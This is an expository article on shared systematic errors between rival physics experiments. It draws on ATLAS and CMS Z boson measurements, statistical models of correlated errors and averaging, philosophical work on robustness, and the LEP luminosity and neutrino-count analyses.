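# Correlated errors between nominally independent physics experiments

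## What rival experiments have in common

Physicists trust a result more when a second group, with its own apparatus and data, gets the same answer. In doing so, they assume that errors in the two experiments are unrelated, but often they are connected. If two groups use the same calibration, program or theoretical prediction, a mistake in it shifts both results together, and comparing them will not reveal it. Such a mistake is a shared error, meaning one that enters two or more results through the same input, tool, method or person. Particle physics is a good field for studying shared errors because its experiments are few and very large, and the groups running them document their inputs in detail.

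The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometre ring at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, collides protons at several points. Two general-purpose detectors, ATLAS and CMS, stand at different collision points, and each belongs to a collaboration of more than 3,000 physicists. In 2022 the LHC began colliding protons at a record energy of 13.6 TeV. Both collaborations measured the cross-section for producing a Z boson, one of the heavy particles that transmit the weak nuclear force, at this energy. A cross-section is a measure of how probable a reaction is, expressed as an area in fractions of a unit called the barn.

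In *Measurements of the inclusive W and Z boson production cross sections*, the CMS Collaboration (2025) measured a Z boson production cross section of 2.021 nanobarns, with an uncertainty of about 0.03. In *Measurement of vector boson production cross sections and their ratios*, the ATLAS Collaboration (2024) measured 1.989, with an uncertainty of 0.077. The results differ by 1.6 percent, which is well within the uncertainties, and part of the difference is expected because CMS counted Z bosons over a slightly wider range of masses. How strongly the agreement supports the results depends on where the numbers used in each measurement came from.

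### The formula, term by term

A cross-section starts as a count:

$$\sigma = \frac{N - N_{\text{bkg}}}{A \times \varepsilon \times L}$$

Here $N$ is the number of events (recorded collisions) that pass the selection, and $N_{\text{bkg}}$ is the background, the number of those events that other processes produced. The acceptance $A$ is the fraction of Z bosons whose decay products enter the region the detector covers with enough momentum to pass the selection. The efficiency $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of those that the detector and its software register. The integrated luminosity $L$ converts a cross-section into an expected number of events. Strictly, the result is the cross-section multiplied by the fraction of Z bosons that decay in the chosen way, which for CMS is into a pair of muons (heavy relatives of the electron). An early CMS paper, *Measurements of Inclusive W and Z Cross Sections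 in pp Collisions* (2010), used the same formula, which has changed little since.

The 2022 data give a worked example. The CMS Collaboration selected 2,998,125 muon pairs and attributed about 35,000 of them to background, which leaves roughly 2,963,000. Its integrated luminosity was 5.01 inverse femtobarns, or 5.01 million inverse nanobarns, so the division gives 0.591 nanobarns. The published figures imply an efficiency of about 77 percent, which raises this to 0.764. An acceptance of 37.8 percent raises it again, to 2.021. (Both collaborations extract the signal with a statistical fit, which amounts to the same division.)

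The event count, $N$, is what the experiments share least. No collision happens in both detectors. Each collaboration has its own trigger, the system that decides within a fraction of a second which events to keep, and its own software for turning electronic signals into particle tracks. A statistical fluctuation in one detector's count does not affect the count in the other.

Most of the remaining terms need simulation, because physicists have to know what a detector would record if the theory were right. First, an event generator uses theory and random sampling (the Monte Carlo method) to produce artificial collisions. Its inputs include parton distribution functions, which are fitted descriptions of how quarks and gluons share a proton's momentum. Further steps turn the outgoing quarks and gluons into sprays of ordinary particles. A detector simulation then follows each particle through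 a model of the detector and calculates the signals it would leave. Finally, the collaboration runs these signals through the same reconstruction software it uses for real data. Simulated and real events come out in the same form, but physicists know what really happened in the simulated ones. For their Z bosons, ATLAS used the generator Sherpa and CMS used MadGraph5_aMC@NLO, but both used the Geant4 toolkit for the detector simulation.

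Simulation first enters in estimating the background. In the CMS sample of Z bosons, background makes up only 1.2 percent of the events. About a quarter of that comes from pairs of top quarks, which both collaborations simulated with the same two programs, POWHEG and PYTHIA 8. The W boson, the electrically charged partner of the Z, has a background that is harder to estimate, made up of jets of particles that contain or imitate a single muon. Both collaborations estimated it from their own data instead of simulation. They looked at muons with a lot of other activity around them, which mostly come from jets, and extrapolated to the isolated muons of the real selection. The CMS Collaboration extrapolated with a straight line and took the difference from a quadratic curve as an uncertainty, while the ATLAS Collaboration did the reverse. They therefore used nearly the same method on separate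 data. If the background near the isolated muons behaves in a way that neither curve can follow, both results could be wrong in the same direction.

Acceptance, $A$, is calculated entirely from theory, as the predicted cross-section inside the covered region divided by the predicted cross-section overall. CMS computed it with the program DYTURBO and the NNPDF 3.1 parton distribution functions, which describe the proton. ATLAS used Sherpa and NNPDF 3.0, so the programs differ but the proton descriptions are successive versions from one family. To keep this dependence on theory separate from the measurement, collaborations also publish a fiducial cross-section, which includes only the covered region and needs no $A$. *Measurements of Inclusive W and Z Cross Sections in pp Collisions* says that such values "incur essentially no theoretical uncertainty". The fiducial values for 2022 are 0.764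 nanobarns for CMS and 0.744 for ATLAS, but they can't be compared directly because the two regions have different limits on momentum, angle and mass. Comparing the experiments therefore requires theory, which is partly common to both.

CMS used its own data to correct the muon efficiency in its simulation. Its physicists took Z bosons that decayed to two muons, required one muon (the tag) to pass strict criteria, and counted how often the other (the probe) passed the requirement under study. They did this in real and simulated events and corrected the simulation by the ratio of the two efficiencies. ATLAS also used Z decays to check its muon efficiencies. If a fault in Geant4 made the simulated detector too good at finding muons, these comparisons would therefore reveal it, and the correction would largely remove it. The method only protects against faults that affect what the tag and probe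 can test.

Each collaboration measures luminosity with its own instruments near the beam pipe, but physicists calibrate them in van der Meer scans, special runs in which the two beams sweep across each other. The collaborations share the beams and much of the analysis method.

A re-analysis by outsiders illustrates how hard it is to check these terms from the count alone. CERN has released some CMS data to the public, and *Searching in CMS Open Data for Dimuon Resonances with Substantial Transverse Momentum* (2019) uses them to extract the Z cross-section again, following an earlier CMS measurement. The number of Z bosons per unit of luminosity varied slightly between subsets of the data, and the analysts could not tell whether the luminosity, the efficiency or something else was responsible. The two factors appear in the formula only as a product, so a count cannot separate them. The analysts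 used the luminosity figures that came with the CMS data and relied on simulated events for part of the efficiency. Their re-analysis therefore shared some of its most important inputs with the original work, even though they wrote new code.

### Statistical and systematic uncertainty

In their review *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results*, Thomas Junk and Louis Lyons (2020) define the error of a measurement as the difference between the result and the unknown true value, and the uncertainty as an estimate of how large that error may be. Physicists often say "error" when they mean "uncertainty", which can make older papers confusing.

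Statistical uncertainty comes from random fluctuation. A count of $N$ random events typically varies by about $\sqrt{N}$, so the count of 2,998,125 muon pairs has a statistical uncertainty of about 1,730, or 0.06 percent. Systematic uncertainty comes from calibration, modelling or method, and more data of the same kind need not reduce it. Papers quote the two separately. In *Measurement of the inclusive cross sections for W and Z boson production*, the CMS Collaboration (2024) reported a Z cross-section of 1952 picobarns for collisions at 13 TeV, with uncertainties of 4 (statistical), 18 (systematic) and 45 (luminosity). Four times as many collisions would halve the statistical uncertainty but would do little by themselves to reduce the luminosity uncertainty. In practice, systematic uncertainties tend to shrink as an experiment runs because collaborations use the new data for calibration,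 but Junk and Lyons note that they often shrink more slowly than statistical ones.

The imbalance between statistical and systematic uncertainty is even larger at 13.6 TeV. In its fiducial Z cross-section, CMS had a statistical uncertainty of 0.06 percent, compared with 1.4 percent from luminosity and 0.42 percent from everything else. ATLAS had a statistical uncertainty of 0.02 percent and a total systematic uncertainty of 2.7 percent. Statistical errors are certainly independent between the experiments, but they are so small here that the independence of the two results depends almost entirely on the systematic errors.

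The correlation coefficient measures how closely two errors move together. It runs from -1 to 1, with 0 for errors that have no linear relation and 1 for errors that always rise and fall in proportion. Errors can be correlated within a single experiment. CMS, for example, divided its W count and its Z count by the same luminosity. If that luminosity is 1 percent too low, both cross-sections come out about 1 percent too high, but their ratio doesn't change. The CMS Collaboration could therefore quote the ratio to 0.64 percent, even though the W cross-section alone was uncertain by about 1.5 percent. The shared luminosity also makes the W result a poor check on the Z result, because a luminosity error would shift both by about the same percentage and comparing them would not reveal it.

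Some correlations follow from the arithmetic in this way, but others require judgement. In its fits, the ATLAS Collaboration treated the luminosity uncertainty as fully correlated between channels and the efficiency uncertainties as uncorrelated between electrons and muons, which few people would dispute. It also treated the signal modelling uncertainties as uncorrelated between W and Z bosons, reasoning that the two arise in different ways. This choice is more debatable, because both were modelled with the same generator and the same description of the proton.

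### Listed and unlisted shared errors

Rival experiments can share equipment as well as calibration, software and theory. ATLAS and CMS receive their protons from the same machine, and if the beam energy were not what the operators believed, both collaborations would assign their cross-sections to the wrong energy. The influence of shared people is harder to trace. Junk and Lyons mention that journals often pick referees from the rival collaboration, which brings in an outside view but also spreads the same habits of thought. They also describe a barrier between collaborations, which keep their statistics committees apart, partly because unpublished results are confidential and partly because members are wary of a competitor's advice.

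Physicists have good reasons for much of this sharing. According to CERN Courier, a particle physics magazine, the field has a deep culture of sharing open-source software, and its measurements are too expensive and complex to replicate completely. A program with thousands of users also probably has fewer bugs than one that a single group wrote for itself. Sharing may well improve each result while making agreement between the results less informative.

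A reader of two agreeing results most needs to know whether the physicists were aware of the shared error. If they were, the published error budgets give its name and size. The CMS budget for these cross-sections has ten systematic lines plus luminosity, and anyone who compares the result with that of ATLAS can decide which sources are common and allow for them, though the estimate may be poor. If nobody had considered the shared error, it is missing from the budgets, so no one can assign it a correlation coefficient and the two results will look more independent than they are.

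Junk and Lyons regard neglected or wrongly dismissed sources as the most problematic kind of systematic error. They say the field's strict threshold for a discovery, a deviation of five standard deviations, is little help here, because an error that no uncertainty covers can produce a false effect of any significance. They also report a criticism of a common way to estimate theoretical uncertainty, in which experimenters compare predictions from several teams of theorists and use the spread as the uncertainty. If all the teams made the same mistake, the spread will be small and the true value may lie outside it. The experimenters' error budget then includes a figure for theoretical uncertainty that leaves out the error the theorists share.

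### What physicists count as replication

Junk and Lyons follow the United States National Academies in separating reproduction from replication. Reproducing a result means getting it again from the same data with the same methods, software and assumptions, which tests only the computation. Replicating it means running a similar analysis with different data, a different technique, or both. Particle physicists usually call a successful replication an "independent confirmation", but drop "independent" if the data sets overlap.

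By that usage, ATLAS and CMS confirm each other independently. Circular colliders have long had several detectors partly for this purpose. The PEP ring in California had five, and LEP, the electron-positron collider that previously occupied the LHC's tunnel, had four. The designs differ deliberately so that a weakness in one technology does not affect every result. But Junk and Lyons qualify their own definition. They write that replications often share sources of systematic error, and may then not be independent even when the data, the apparatus and the collaborations all are. Experiments are customarily called independent on the basis of their data, and these experiments share almost none.

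Junk and Lyons's most striking example of false replication is the Θ⁺, a supposed particle made of five quarks. Four experiments reported evidence for it in 2003, at four to five standard deviations, and six more followed within a couple of years. Other searches, many with far more events, found nothing. One of the original experiments collected much more data with the same reaction and beam energy and failed to confirm its own result. Junk and Lyons conclude that the particle does not exist. The possible causes they name are poor background estimates, weak methods for judging significance, selections that physicists made while looking at the outcome, and bad luck. Bad luck is not a shared error, and none of the other causes is a single faulty input common to all ten experiments, so the case is better evidence for shared habits of analysis than for shared tools.

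For common tools the W and Z measurements are the clearer illustration, because the papers name them. The inputs and methods that have come up so far enter the formula at these points:

| Shared input or method | Experiments that use it | Term it enters |
|---|---|---|
| LHC beams and their energy | ATLAS, CMS and the other LHC detectors | No single term; an error attaches $\sigma$ to the wrong energy |
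| Van der Meer scans | ATLAS, CMS | $L$ |
| Geant4 | ATLAS, CMS | $\varepsilon$, $N_{\text{bkg}}$ |
| POWHEG with PYTHIA 8, for top-quark events | ATLAS, CMS | $N_{\text{bkg}}$ |
| NNPDF parton distribution functions | ATLAS (version 3.0), CMS (version 3.1) | $A$; through simulated events also $\varepsilon$ and $N_{\text{bkg}}$ |
| DYTURBO | CMS, for the acceptance; ATLAS, for the prediction it compares with its result | $A$ in CMS; no term in ATLAS |
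| Z decays to muons as a test of efficiency | ATLAS, CMS, each with its own data | $\varepsilon$ |
| Extrapolation from non-isolated muons | ATLAS, CMS, for W bosons only | $N_{\text{bkg}}$ |
| Luminosity figures for the CMS data released to the public | CMS and the outside re-analysis | $L$ |

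## How a shared error affects agreement and averages

A short calculation gives the effect of shared inputs exactly. Suppose that $n$ experiments measure a quantity whose true value is $T$. Each result is then

$$x_i = T + s + e_i$$

Here $s$ is the shared error, which is the same in every result, and $e_i$ is the private error of experiment $i$, which comes from its own event count, detector and analysis. The private errors are independent of each other and of $s$.

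A luminosity error multiplies a cross-section instead of adding to it, but a shared error of a few percent still shifts two similar results by almost the same amount. If ATLAS and CMS had both underestimated their luminosity by 2 percent in 2022, their Z cross-sections, 1.989 and 2.021 nanobarns, would both be too high. Correcting the error would lower each by about 0.04 nanobarns but shrink the gap between them only from 0.032 to 0.031.

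### Why agreement cannot reveal the error

Subtracting one result from another gives

$$x_i - x_j = e_i - e_j$$

The true value cancels, and so does the shared error. To test agreement among several results, physicists usually calculate chi-squared, the sum of the squared distances between each result and the average, in units of the uncertainty:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{(x_i - \bar{x})^2}{\sigma_e^2}$$

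Here $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation of the private errors, assumed equal in all the experiments. If the results differ only through these errors, chi-squared is $n-1$ on average, and a much larger value means that something is probably wrong. But the average $\bar{x}$ also contains $s$, so $s$ drops out of every term in the sum.

For example, suppose the true value is 100 and four experiments each have an independent uncertainty of 1. An unnoticed calibration error adds 3 to every result, and the experiments report 103.9, 101.9, 103.4 and 102.4. Chi-squared is 2.5, close to the expected 3, so the results appear consistent. Their average is 102.9 with an apparent uncertainty of 0.5, which puts the true value almost six standard deviations away. With a correct calibration, the results would have been 100.9, 98.9, 100.4 and 99.4, and chi-squared would still have been 2.5.

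If physicists include a shared error in each result's uncertainty but mistakenly treat it as independent, chi-squared tends to come out low, because the shared error doesn't add to the scatter between results. If half of each result's variance is shared, for example, four results will give a chi-squared of 1.5 on average instead of 3. Overestimating the independent errors also lowers chi-squared, so a low value doesn't identify the cause.

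The error $s$ cancels completely only because it is the same in every result. If a faulty input shifts one result by 3 units and another by 1, their difference is off by 2 units. If another experiment doesn't use the input, its difference from the others contains all of $s$.

### The effective number of results

Averaging reduces the private errors, which partly cancel, but has no effect on the shared one. If $\sigma_s$ is the standard deviation of the shared error, the variance of the average is

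$$\text{Var}(\bar{x}) = \sigma_s^2 + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{n}$$

The total variance of a single result is $\sigma^2 = \sigma_s^2 + \sigma_e^2$. Since the errors of two results have only $s$ in common, their correlation coefficient is $r = \sigma_s^2/\sigma^2$, the shared fraction of the variance. Substituting this gives

$$\text{Var}(\bar{x}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1 + (n-1)r]$$

An average of $n$ independent results would have a variance of $\sigma^2/n$. The correlated results are therefore worth as much as a smaller number of independent ones:

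$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

Four results with $r = 0.5$ are equivalent to $4/2.5 = 1.6$ independent results. As $n$ grows, the effective number approaches $1/r$, so results with $r = 0.5$ are never equivalent to more than two independent ones, however many there are.

| Number of results | $r = 0.1$ | $r = 0.5$ | $r = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.82 | 1.33 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 3.08 | 1.60 | 1.08 |
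| 10 | 5.26 | 1.82 | 1.10 |
| Limit for very many | 10 | 2 | 1.11 |

Suppose the shared and private errors are both 1 percent, so that $r = 0.5$ and each result has a total uncertainty of 1.41 percent. The average of four such results has an uncertainty of 1.12 percent. Physicists who knew the total uncertainty but ignored the correlation would quote 0.71 percent, and those unaware of the shared error would quote 0.5 percent, less than half the correct figure.

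The correlation can also change over time. More data reduce the private errors, so if the shared error stays the same, $r$ rises even as both experiments become more precise.

### Weighting unequal results

When physicists combine results, they give the more precise ones more weight. The standard method is the best linear unbiased estimate, or BLUE. *BLUE* (2020), which describes software for the method, explains the name. The estimate is linear because it is a weighted sum of the results, unbiased because over many repetitions it would average to the true value, and best because it has the smallest variance.

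For two results with total uncertainties $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, where the second is less precise, the weights must add up to 1 to avoid bias. If $w$ is the weight of the second result, the estimate and its variance are

$$\hat{x} = (1-w)\,x_1 + w\,x_2$$

$$V = (1-w)^2\sigma_1^2 + w^2\sigma_2^2 + 2w(1-w)\,r\sigma_1\sigma_2$$

The variance is smallest where its derivative with respect to $w$ is zero, which gives

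$$w = \frac{\sigma_1^2 - r\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

The denominator is the variance of $x_2 - x_1$, so it is positive. The numerator becomes negative when $r$ exceeds $\sigma_1/\sigma_2$, the ratio of the smaller uncertainty to the larger. The less precise result then gets a negative weight, and the estimate lies outside the range of the two results.

*Information and treatment of unknown correlations in the combination of measurements* (2013) gives an example with results of 99 ± 4 and 101 ± 8 and a correlation of 0.875. The weights are 1.5 and -0.5, and the estimate is 98.00 ± 3.16, below both results. A shared error can explain why the estimate is so low. For example, the shared error could have a standard deviation of 4 in the first result and 7 in the second, with an independent error of about 3.9 in the second alone. Because the shared error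 moves the second result further, the gap of 2 suggests that it has raised both. The best guess is that it has raised the first result by 1, which gives 98.

*Combining parameter values or p-values* (2017) calls this kind of extrapolation "entirely sensible", but adds that the estimate becomes sensitive to the exact uncertainties and correlations, so it may be unwise to combine highly correlated results. In the example, a correlation of 0.5 would give the second result no weight and leave an uncertainty of 4, while a correlation of 1 would give an estimate of 97 with no uncertainty. *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method* (2016) points out that assuming a correlation of 1 is not always cautious when the correlation is unknown. For two results, the cautious choice is $r = \sigma_1/\sigma_2$, where the combined uncertainty is largest.

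Negative weights cannot occur if the shared error is equal in both results, as in the original model. The product $r\sigma_1\sigma_2$ is then $\sigma_s^2$, which is at most $\sigma_1^2$, and the formula reduces to the weights given by the private errors alone. Listing such an error correctly increases the quoted uncertainty but does not change the average. BLUE can correct for a shared error only if the difference between the results contains some of it and physicists know about the error and can estimate $r$, which is often hard with real data.

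### A yes-or-no discovery

Some experiments address a yes-or-no question, such as whether a new particle exists. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of their evidence. It is the probability of the reported results if the answer is yes, divided by their probability if the answer is no. Multiplying the prior odds of a yes by this ratio gives the odds after the results are reported.

Suppose that every experiment detects a real signal without fail, and that each has a 5 percent chance of reporting a signal that doesn't exist, for private reasons. If there is no signal, $n$ experiments all report one with probability $0.05^n$, so the likelihood ratio is $20^n$. Now add a 1 percent chance of a shared fault that makes every experiment report a signal. The ratio becomes

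$$\frac{1}{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.05^n}$$

| Agreeing experiments | Likelihood ratio without the fault | Likelihood ratio with the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 17 |
| 2 | 400 | 80 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 99 |
| 4 | 160,000 | 99.9 |

With the fault, the ratio can't exceed 100, because the denominator can't fall below 0.01. The fault is a minor concern for a single experiment, since it is one fifth as likely as a private false alarm. But two experiments have a 1.25 percent chance of agreeing on a signal that isn't there, and four fifths of that chance comes from the fault.

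The difference matters most for surprising claims. If the odds against a new particle were 1,000 to 1 beforehand, three independent reports would raise its probability to 89 percent, but three reports that might share the fault would raise it to only 9 percent.

Stricter thresholds for discovery don't help. At five standard deviations, the chance of a false alarm from random fluctuation is about one in 3.5 million. If fluctuation were the only cause of error private to each experiment, one experiment would already have a ratio of almost 100, and a second would add practically nothing. This quantifies Junk and Lyons's point that the threshold gives little protection against neglected systematic errors.

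### What has to be independent

Philosophers of science call a result robust if several different methods produce it. They agree that the methods must differ, but they dispute which kind of difference makes agreement informative. In 1966 the biologist Richard Levins described a robust conclusion as "the intersection of independent lies". In 1981 the philosopher William Wimsatt gave a probability argument for the idea, which Schupbach sets out in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*. If each of $n$ methods misleads with probability $p_0$, and they fail independently, all of them mislead with probability $p_0^n$. Wimsatt concluded that an additional method always increases reliability.

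With $p_0 = 0.05$, this is the discovery example without the fault. Wimsatt's conclusion still holds with the fault included, because a fourth experiment raises the ratio from 98.8 to 99.9, but the argument greatly overstates the gain. Similarly, a fifth measurement still reduces the uncertainty of an average, though never below $\sigma_s$.

Wimsatt asked for "at least partial independence". Houkes, Seselja and Vaesen (2023) describe critics who hold that agreement among theoretical models provides only illusory evidence, mainly because the models fail this condition. That conclusion would be too strong for experiments, because four results with $r = 0.5$ are worth less than two independent ones but more than a single result.

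Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, reached a more surprising conclusion. They found that two positive reports from one instrument sometimes support a hypothesis better than one report from each of two independent instruments. In their model an instrument is either perfectly reliable, with probability $q$, or a randomizer, which gives a positive report with probability $a$ whatever the truth. Repeating a test with the same instrument is the better choice when

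$$(1-a)(1-q) > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

In other words, it is better when the instrument is unlikely to be reliable and a randomizer would seldom give a positive report. Two positive reports in a row then suggest that the instrument isn't a randomizer after all. With $a$ and $q$ both at 0.2, and a hypothesis that starts at 50 percent, Bovens and Hartmann calculated a final probability of 80 percent for one instrument and 77 percent for two. (They assumed that the effect under test occurs in 90 percent of cases if the hypothesis is true, and in 10 percent if it is false.)

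The result depends on unreliable instruments behaving randomly. Suppose the 1 percent fault in the discovery example made each experiment report a signal or no signal with equal probability. Three agreeing experiments would then have a likelihood ratio of about 720, and each further agreeing experiment would roughly double it, without limit. Physicists would also soon notice the fault, because the experiments would contradict each other. In the model for measurements, such random behaviour would count as private error, which raises chi-squared and shrinks with averaging. A wrong luminosity or a wrong theoretical prediction doesn't behave this way.

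Claveau made this objection in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (2013). He imagined calculating the correlation between unemployment benefits and unemployment twice, with the same data and software. If another factor causes both benefits and unemployment, the two answers will certainly agree and will be equally misleading. Claveau replaced the randomizer with a biased source, which always gives the same report whether or not the hypothesis is true. If two sources share both their reliability and the direction of their bias, a second positive report adds nothing. This is the same as $r = 1$ in the formula for the effective number of results, where any number of results counts as one.

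Claveau's main physics example is the OPERA experiment, whose 2011 data seemed to show neutrinos travelling faster than light. He argued that an exact repetition with the same equipment would have persuaded nobody, because physicists already suspected a systematic bias, which a repetition would reproduce. The ICARUS experiment used the same neutrino beam from CERN but had its own detector, so it could expose a fault in OPERA's detector, which turned out to be the cause of the anomaly. However, a fault in the beam could have distorted both results.

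Most rival experiments, like OPERA and ICARUS, are partly independent. In the discovery example, each experiment has a total false-alarm rate of 5.95 percent, of which 1 percentage point comes from the shared fault. With that total fixed, agreement is stronger evidence when more of the false alarms are independent. Two agreeing reports have a likelihood ratio of 80 with the actual split, compared with 282 if all the false alarms were independent and 17, the same as for one report, if all were shared.

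Claveau found, however, that when the initial probability that a source is reliable is below 0.18, making two sources more independent can weaken the support from their agreement, because it lowers the probability that either is reliable. Other philosophers have since disputed his measure of partial independence. In any case, few physicists would give an established collaboration such a low initial probability of being reliable.

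Claveau set calibration errors aside, which is a more serious limitation for particle physics. A source that is biased in his sense gives no information about the hypothesis, but a miscalibrated measurement still gives some, because anyone who learns the size of the error can subtract it. Luminosity errors are calibration errors, and $x_i = T + s + e_i$ describes them better than either philosophical model. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) comes somewhat closer to real measurements by modelling reliable instruments that have random errors and biased ones that don't always give the same answer.

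### Ruling out a shared fault

*Robust Evidence and Secure Evidence Claims* (Staley, 2004) distinguishes the strength of evidence from its security. Strength is how strongly the data support a hypothesis if the assumptions behind the data are correct. Security is how well the claim to have such evidence would survive if an assumption failed. In the discovery example, the ratio of 8,000 measures the strength of the three reports if they share no fault, and the 1 percent chance of a shared fault weakens their security. The distinction is especially useful for unlisted shared errors because, without their probability, nobody can calculate a corrected ratio like the 99 in the example.

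Staley gives the example of two particle detectors that use different technologies but stand behind the same shielding. Physicists count a particle only when both detectors produce a signal. If some unsuspected radiation can penetrate the shielding, it will set off both detectors despite their different technologies. Staley proposes keeping the particles of interest away from the detectors and seeing whether the joint signals continue. He calls this discriminant validation, a check that the methods don't agree when the thing they are supposed to detect is absent.

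In the discovery example, a run with no possible signal would expose the fault, because every experiment would still report a signal. For measurements, experiments can measure a quantity whose true value is known, so that the difference from that value is $s + e_i$. Each check works only if the fault is present during the test. For example, an error in the predicted background from proton collisions won't show up while the beams are off.

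Schupbach thinks the emphasis on independence is a mistake. His main example is Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid, which the botanist Robert Brown saw in pollen grains in 1827. Brown saw the same motion with pollen from other plants and then with inorganic powders, including a fragment of the Sphinx. These experiments had nearly everything in common, and many faults would have affected them all. Schupbach argues that they were still valuable because each eliminated a rival explanation. For example, if a vital force in living matter had caused the motion, the powdered stone should not have moved. On his account, a new method adds support if the favoured hypothesis would explain a positive result and a rival not yet ruled out would explain a negative one.

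The discovery example supports his point. After two experiments report a signal, the shared fault is the main alternative to a real signal. A third experiment subject to the fault would report a signal under either explanation, so its agreement raises the likelihood ratio only from 80 to 99. If the third experiment is free of the fault but has the same 5 percent rate of private false alarms, its agreement raises the ratio to about 1,600. Similarly, the difference between two measurements contains some of $s$ only if one of them doesn't use the shared input or if they differ in their sensitivity to it.

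But Schupbach's method requires someone to think of the rival explanation, which nobody has done for an unlisted shared error. Varying as much as possible between experiments may eliminate such an error by luck, which is a good reason to seek independence even without a particular rival in mind. There is also disagreement about how far his account extends beyond experiments. In *Robustness Reexamined*, Harris (2025) examines its limits when the agreeing results come from theoretical models.

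Experiments and models are hard to separate in particle physics, where measurements depend on simulation. Boge (2021), in *Why trust a simulation?*, argues that physicists can trust such measurements because they vary the simulation and check that the result stays nearly the same. They change the modelling assumptions, the way simulated data enter the analysis, and the tunes, which are sets of adjustable parameters fitted to earlier data. Boge's shorter essay, *TUNE IN AND FIND OUT*, gives the example of hadronization, in which quarks and gluons form composite particles. One model treats the field between quarks as a string that can tear, and another groups the quarks into clusters. Physicists take the spread between the results as an uncertainty.

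Like the spread between theorists' predictions, the spread between simulations does not include any error that all the simulations share. Changing the method of analysis may not remove such an error. Boge describes one technique that calculates as much as possible directly from theory, but it still needs a function for the detector's response, and physicists usually set that function's parameters using simulated data.

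Boge concludes that physicists can rely on the simulation models as instruments, much as they rely on a pressure gauge after calibration. He doesn't claim that the models describe nature accurately. ATLAS and CMS each use several tunes of the same model for different purposes, which would be strange if the parameters were physical quantities with one correct value. On this view, two experiments that use the same simulation resemble two laboratories that use the same make of gauge. Each laboratory can calibrate its own gauge, but if both use the same faulty standard, their readings will agree but be wrong.

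## The luminosity errors common to the four LEP experiments

The four experiments at LEP agreed closely but shared two errors in their luminosity. LEP collided electrons with positrons, their antiparticles, from 1989 to 2000. Until 1995 it ran at energies near 91 GeV, where such collisions readily produce Z bosons. Its four collaborations, ALEPH, DELPHI, L3 and OPAL, together recorded about 17 million Z decays. They used these decays, among other things, to count the kinds of neutrino. In 2019 physicists calculated that these two errors had lowered all four counts. The published error budgets allowed for one error but omitted the other.

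### Counting neutrinos

Neutrinos leave no signal in these detectors, so the collaborations had to infer how often a Z decays into them. Each kind of light neutrino gives the Z another way to decay, so the Z decays faster. This lowers the peak cross-section for producing hadrons, which are particles made of quarks.

*Precision Electroweak Measurements on the Z Resonance* (2006), the joint final report on these data, sets out the calculation in terms of widths, which are decay rates expressed as energies. The total width of the Z is

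$$\Gamma_Z = \Gamma_{\text{had}} + 3\,\Gamma_{\ell\ell} + N_\nu\,\Gamma_{\nu\nu}$$

Here $\Gamma_{\text{had}}$ is the width for decays into hadrons, $\Gamma_{\ell\ell}$ the width for each of the three charged leptons (the electron, muon and tau), and $\Gamma_{\nu\nu}$ the width for each of the $N_\nu$ kinds of neutrino. If $m_Z$ is the mass of the Z, the hadronic cross-section at the peak is

$$\sigma_{\text{had}} = \frac{12\pi}{m_Z^2}\,\frac{\Gamma_{\ell\ell}\,\Gamma_{\text{had}}}{\Gamma_Z^2}$$

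Eliminating $\Gamma_Z$ and dividing by $\Gamma_{\ell\ell}$ gives

$$N_\nu\,\frac{\Gamma_{\nu\nu}}{\Gamma_{\ell\ell}} = \sqrt{\frac{12\pi R}{m_Z^2\,\sigma_{\text{had}}}} - R - 3$$

where $R$ is the ratio of $\Gamma_{\text{had}}$ to $\Gamma_{\ell\ell}$. (This leaves out a correction of about 0.002 for the mass of the tau.) With the LEP averages, a cross-section of 41.54 nanobarns and an $R$ of 20.77, the right-hand side is 29.71 - 20.77 - 3, or 5.94. The Standard Model, the accepted theory of particle physics, predicts that $\Gamma_{\nu\nu}$ is 1.99 times $\Gamma_{\ell\ell}$, so there are about 2.98 kinds of neutrino.

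The luminosity cancels out of the ratio $R$ but not out of the cross-section, and the neutrino number is very sensitive to luminosity errors. A luminosity that is 0.1 percent too low makes the cross-section 0.1 percent too high. The square root then falls by 0.05 percent, or 0.0149, and dividing by 1.99 gives a drop of 0.0075 in the neutrino number. Physicists write this as

$$\delta N_\nu \approx -7.5\,\frac{\Delta L}{L}$$

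where $\Delta L/L$ is the relative error in the luminosity and $\delta N_\nu$ is the correction it calls for.

The collaborations obtained 2.983 ± 0.013 (ALEPH), 2.984 ± 0.017 (DELPHI), 2.978 ± 0.014 (L3) and 2.984 ± 0.013 (OPAL). The largest and smallest results differ by 0.006. Each uncertainty includes a listed shared part of 0.0050, mostly from the theory behind the luminosity. With that part removed, chi-squared for the four results is about 0.14, when 3 would be typical, so they agree more closely than their remaining uncertainties suggest. The combined result was 2.9840 ± 0.0082.

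This is almost two standard deviations below three, the number of neutrinos in the Standard Model. A deviation that large arises by chance about one time in twenty. *Electroweak Precision Data* noted the deviation, but also reported that the combination of all the Z measurements had a chi-squared of 36.5 for 31 degrees of freedom, which it described as "very good agreement".

### Luminosity from Bhabha scattering

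The LEP collaborations measured luminosity using Bhabha scattering, in which an electron and a positron deflect each other, rather than van der Meer scans. At small angles the reaction is almost entirely electromagnetic, so theorists can calculate its cross-section very accurately from quantum electrodynamics, the theory of electric charges and light. Dividing the number of Bhabha events by this cross-section gives the luminosity.

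Each collaboration counted these events with a pair of small detectors close to the beam pipe, one on either side of the collision point. Most covered angles from about 25 to 60 milliradians (1.4 to 3.4 degrees) from the beam. They recorded at least twice as many Bhabha events as hadronic Z decays at the peak, so statistical errors were small. The main experimental difficulty was geometrical, because a small error in the position of a detector's inner edge changes the count noticeably. Most of the particles are near that edge, since their number per unit of angle falls as $1/\theta^3$, where $\theta$ is the angle from the beam.

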